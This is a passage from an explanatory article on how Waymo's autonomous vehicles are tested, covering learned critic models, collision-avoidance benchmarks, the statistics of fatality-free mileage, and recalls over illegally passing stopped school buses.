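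In May, Waymo had also recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Those cars would have passed a test that only requires slowing, like AutoMT's metamorphic relation for red lights.

### What Waymo has published about its tests

Waymo described its development process in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). One large "foundation model" is the basis for the driving software, a simulator and a critic, which is a learned model that grades driving. The critic searches recorded drives for poor behaviour, and Waymo uses the results to create better training examples. The changed software then drives in the simulator, where the critic grades it again.

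A critic can review far more driving than people can, including manoeuvres for which nobody has written a rule, but it is an oracle that can be wrong. The critic and the driving software share a foundation model, so they may make the same mistakes, as could DeepXplore's steering networks, which were trained on the same recordings. If neither recognised a stop arm on an unusual bus, the critic would classify driving past the bus as acceptable. Waymo's description gives no rates of missed faults or false alarms for the critic.

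*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo, describes a more specific test. It places the software in dangerous situations, such as another car pulling out in front, and compares its performance with a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the hazard. Across groups of these situations, the software should avoid collisions and serious injuries at least as well as the model. This is a demanding standard for collisions, but a car could still meet it after driving past a stopped school bus, provided it hit no one.

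Outsiders can read about these methods but can't run Waymo's software, simulator or critic to check the results. They have better access to its crash record. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, which publishes much of the information, and Waymo publishes crash data that researchers can compare with those reports. To calculate a crash rate, researchers also need the number of miles driven, which comes from Waymo.

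### How many miles without a death?

A crash rate measures how the whole car performs on real roads, including its sensors, software and remote assistance. Nobody has to decide whether each manoeuvre was correct. But serious crashes are rare, so the fleet has to drive a very long distance before the rate is reliable.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. They used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of no deaths in m miles is

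e^(−rm).

For r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this probability falls to 5% when

m = ln(20)/r ≈ 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

If the cars' true death rate were higher than 1.09, they would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Driving that distance without a death therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1.09. If there is one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

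Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. At two million miles a week, they would have reached about 240 million by late November 2026, but the fleet has grown considerably since July 2025, so the total has probably passed 275 million. People have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo's software does not appear to have been at fault, but the figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of who caused them.

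Waymo also changes its software long before the fleet can drive 275 million miles on it. The release of 20 August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, and Waymo began replacing that software 11 weeks later. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 22 million miles in that time, or 8% of the required distance. Miles driven with earlier versions are evidence about a new version only to the extent that it drives the same way.

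The assumption of independence is also doubtful for cars that share software. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes. If one fault can affect many cars at once, serious crashes may come in clusters, and a long period without any is less reassuring than the formula implies.

### Fewer crashes and repeated violations

Because deaths are rare, Waymo mostly uses more frequent types of crashes to compare its cars with human drivers. Around the time of the December recall, it claimed 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By September 2026, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

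The comparison depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and conditions, and on estimating how many of their crashes go unreported. Waymo's researchers have produced much of the research behind it. But even if the human crash rate used in the comparison were twice the true rate, Waymo's cars would still have 90% fewer serious crashes, rather than 95%.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that there is too little evidence for strong claims about deaths. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen also argue that safety should include obeying legal and ethical constraints, which an average crash rate doesn't measure.

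In his statement announcing the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that their behaviour around school buses should be better (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Both can be true because most violations don't cause a crash. Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over some distance and a driverless fleet has 80, which is 80% fewer. Suppose also that the fleet passes 100 stopped school buses over that distance, and that one such violation in 1,000 injures a child. The expected number of injury crashes rises only from 80 to 80.1, but the added risk falls almost entirely on children getting on or off a bus.

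Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In the incident of 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo considered how often human drivers commit such violations before deciding on the December recall. But unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it until the company releases a fix that works.
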